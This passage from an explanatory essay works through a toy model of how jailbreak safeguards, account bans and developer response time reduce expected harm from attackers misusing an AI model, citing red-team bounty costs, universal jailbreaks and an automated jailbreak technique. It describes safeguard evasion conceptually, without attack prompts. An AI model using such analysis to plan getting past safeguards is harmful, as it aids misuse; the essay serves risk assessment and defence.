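$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unguarded}}(r/Q)$$

The attacker makes the same progress as before, but later.

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten people a year make an attempt and each success causes 100 million dollars of damage. Each attacker works 40 hours a week and would use five answers a week from an unguarded assistant. Getting an answer past the safeguards takes five hours. The system also bans the account after every ten answers, and a new account takes 30 hours to obtain, so bans add three hours per answer. Evasion then takes $5 \times 8 = 40$ hours for every 40 hours of useful work, so the whole project takes twice as long as it would with an unguarded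 assistant.

| Time spent before giving up | Share of attackers | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance of success, unguarded | Chance of success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 20 weeks | 30% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 40 weeks | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2% |

The 0.1% in the last column is the chance of success after five weeks with an unguarded assistant. Weighted by the shares, the average chance of success is 0.16% without an assistant, 1.4% with an unguarded one and 0.41% with a guarded one. With ten attempts a year, the expected harm is 1.6, 14 and 4.1 million dollars. The guarded assistant adds 2.5 million dollars a year to the expected harm, and the unguarded one would add 12.4 million.

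If the limit is $3.5 million, the developer can release the guarded assistant, but only with the bans in place. Without them, evasion would take 25 hours for every 40 hours of useful work. If we interpolate linearly between the known chances of success, the added harm would then be $4.8 million, which is over the limit.

The developer's response time matters once someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Suppose the expected harm rises to the unguarded level until the developer repairs the safeguards. Each month of exposure then adds (14 − 4.1)/12, or about 0.8 million dollars. One month of exposure a year brings the added harm to 3.3 million, just under the limit, and three months bring it to 5 million. If there were three jailbreaks a year and the developer repaired the safeguards within a week each time, the total would be only 3.1 million.

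The sudden jump is a pessimistic assumption, because attackers need weeks to make use of a jailbreak. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so they consider a one-month response fast enough in that scenario. They chose one month arbitrarily, and describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

### How far to trust the hours

The result depends heavily on whether the red team resembles real attackers. In the illustration, if attackers needed four hours per answer instead of eight, the added harm would rise from $2.5 million to $5.8 million. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-team members who are more skilled than the expected attackers, have at least as many resources, and own no shares in the developer.

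Reward programs meet these conditions only partly. Sharma and colleagues paid 95,000 dollars in total, about 20 dollars per estimated hour, which may have been too little to attract highly skilled people. They also chose participants partly for their ethical judgment, which real attackers may lack. On the other hand, the UK institute expects a novice to need far longer than the seven hours its expert took. Money could make up for some of the missing skill. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with less than 30,000 dollars to spend, so some novices could afford an attack at FAR.AI's price of 14,000 dollars.

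A bigger problem is that attackers can reuse a universal jailbreak once they find it, whereas the illustration assumes that every answer takes them extra time. The only universal jailbreak that participants found for Anthropic's single-classifier design took 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. If every attacker in the illustration spent that time once and then worked unhindered, the added harm would be 9.7 million dollars, only about a fifth less than with no safeguards. If the first finder shared the method, the others wouldn't need to spend the 100 hours.

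A high hour count is worth much more when the developer also finds and repairs jailbreaks quickly. Suppose each jailbreak works for four weeks and finding the next one takes another 100 hours. Attackers could do useful work in four weeks out of every six and a half, and the added harm would be 4.8 million dollars. If each jailbreak worked for only one week, attackers with 20 weeks or more would do better without the assistant. An evaluation that reports only the hours to the first universal jailbreak leaves out the developer's response time, which is what differs between these two cases.

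Figures for the hours an attack takes also go out of date. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Figures based on human experts working without such a tool may now overstate the time an attacker needs.

A safeguard that takes the same number of hours to jailbreak protects less when the model behind it improves. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes the institute's test, a simulated company network that the models attacked without the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, at a median cost of 168 dollars. An attacker who spends six hours finding a jailbreak therefore gains much more if it works on GPT-6.2 Astra than if it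 works on GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when an attacker can do great harm quickly or with few requests. A developer that needs even a day to repair a safeguard can't rely on the repair to stop an attack that finishes within hours.
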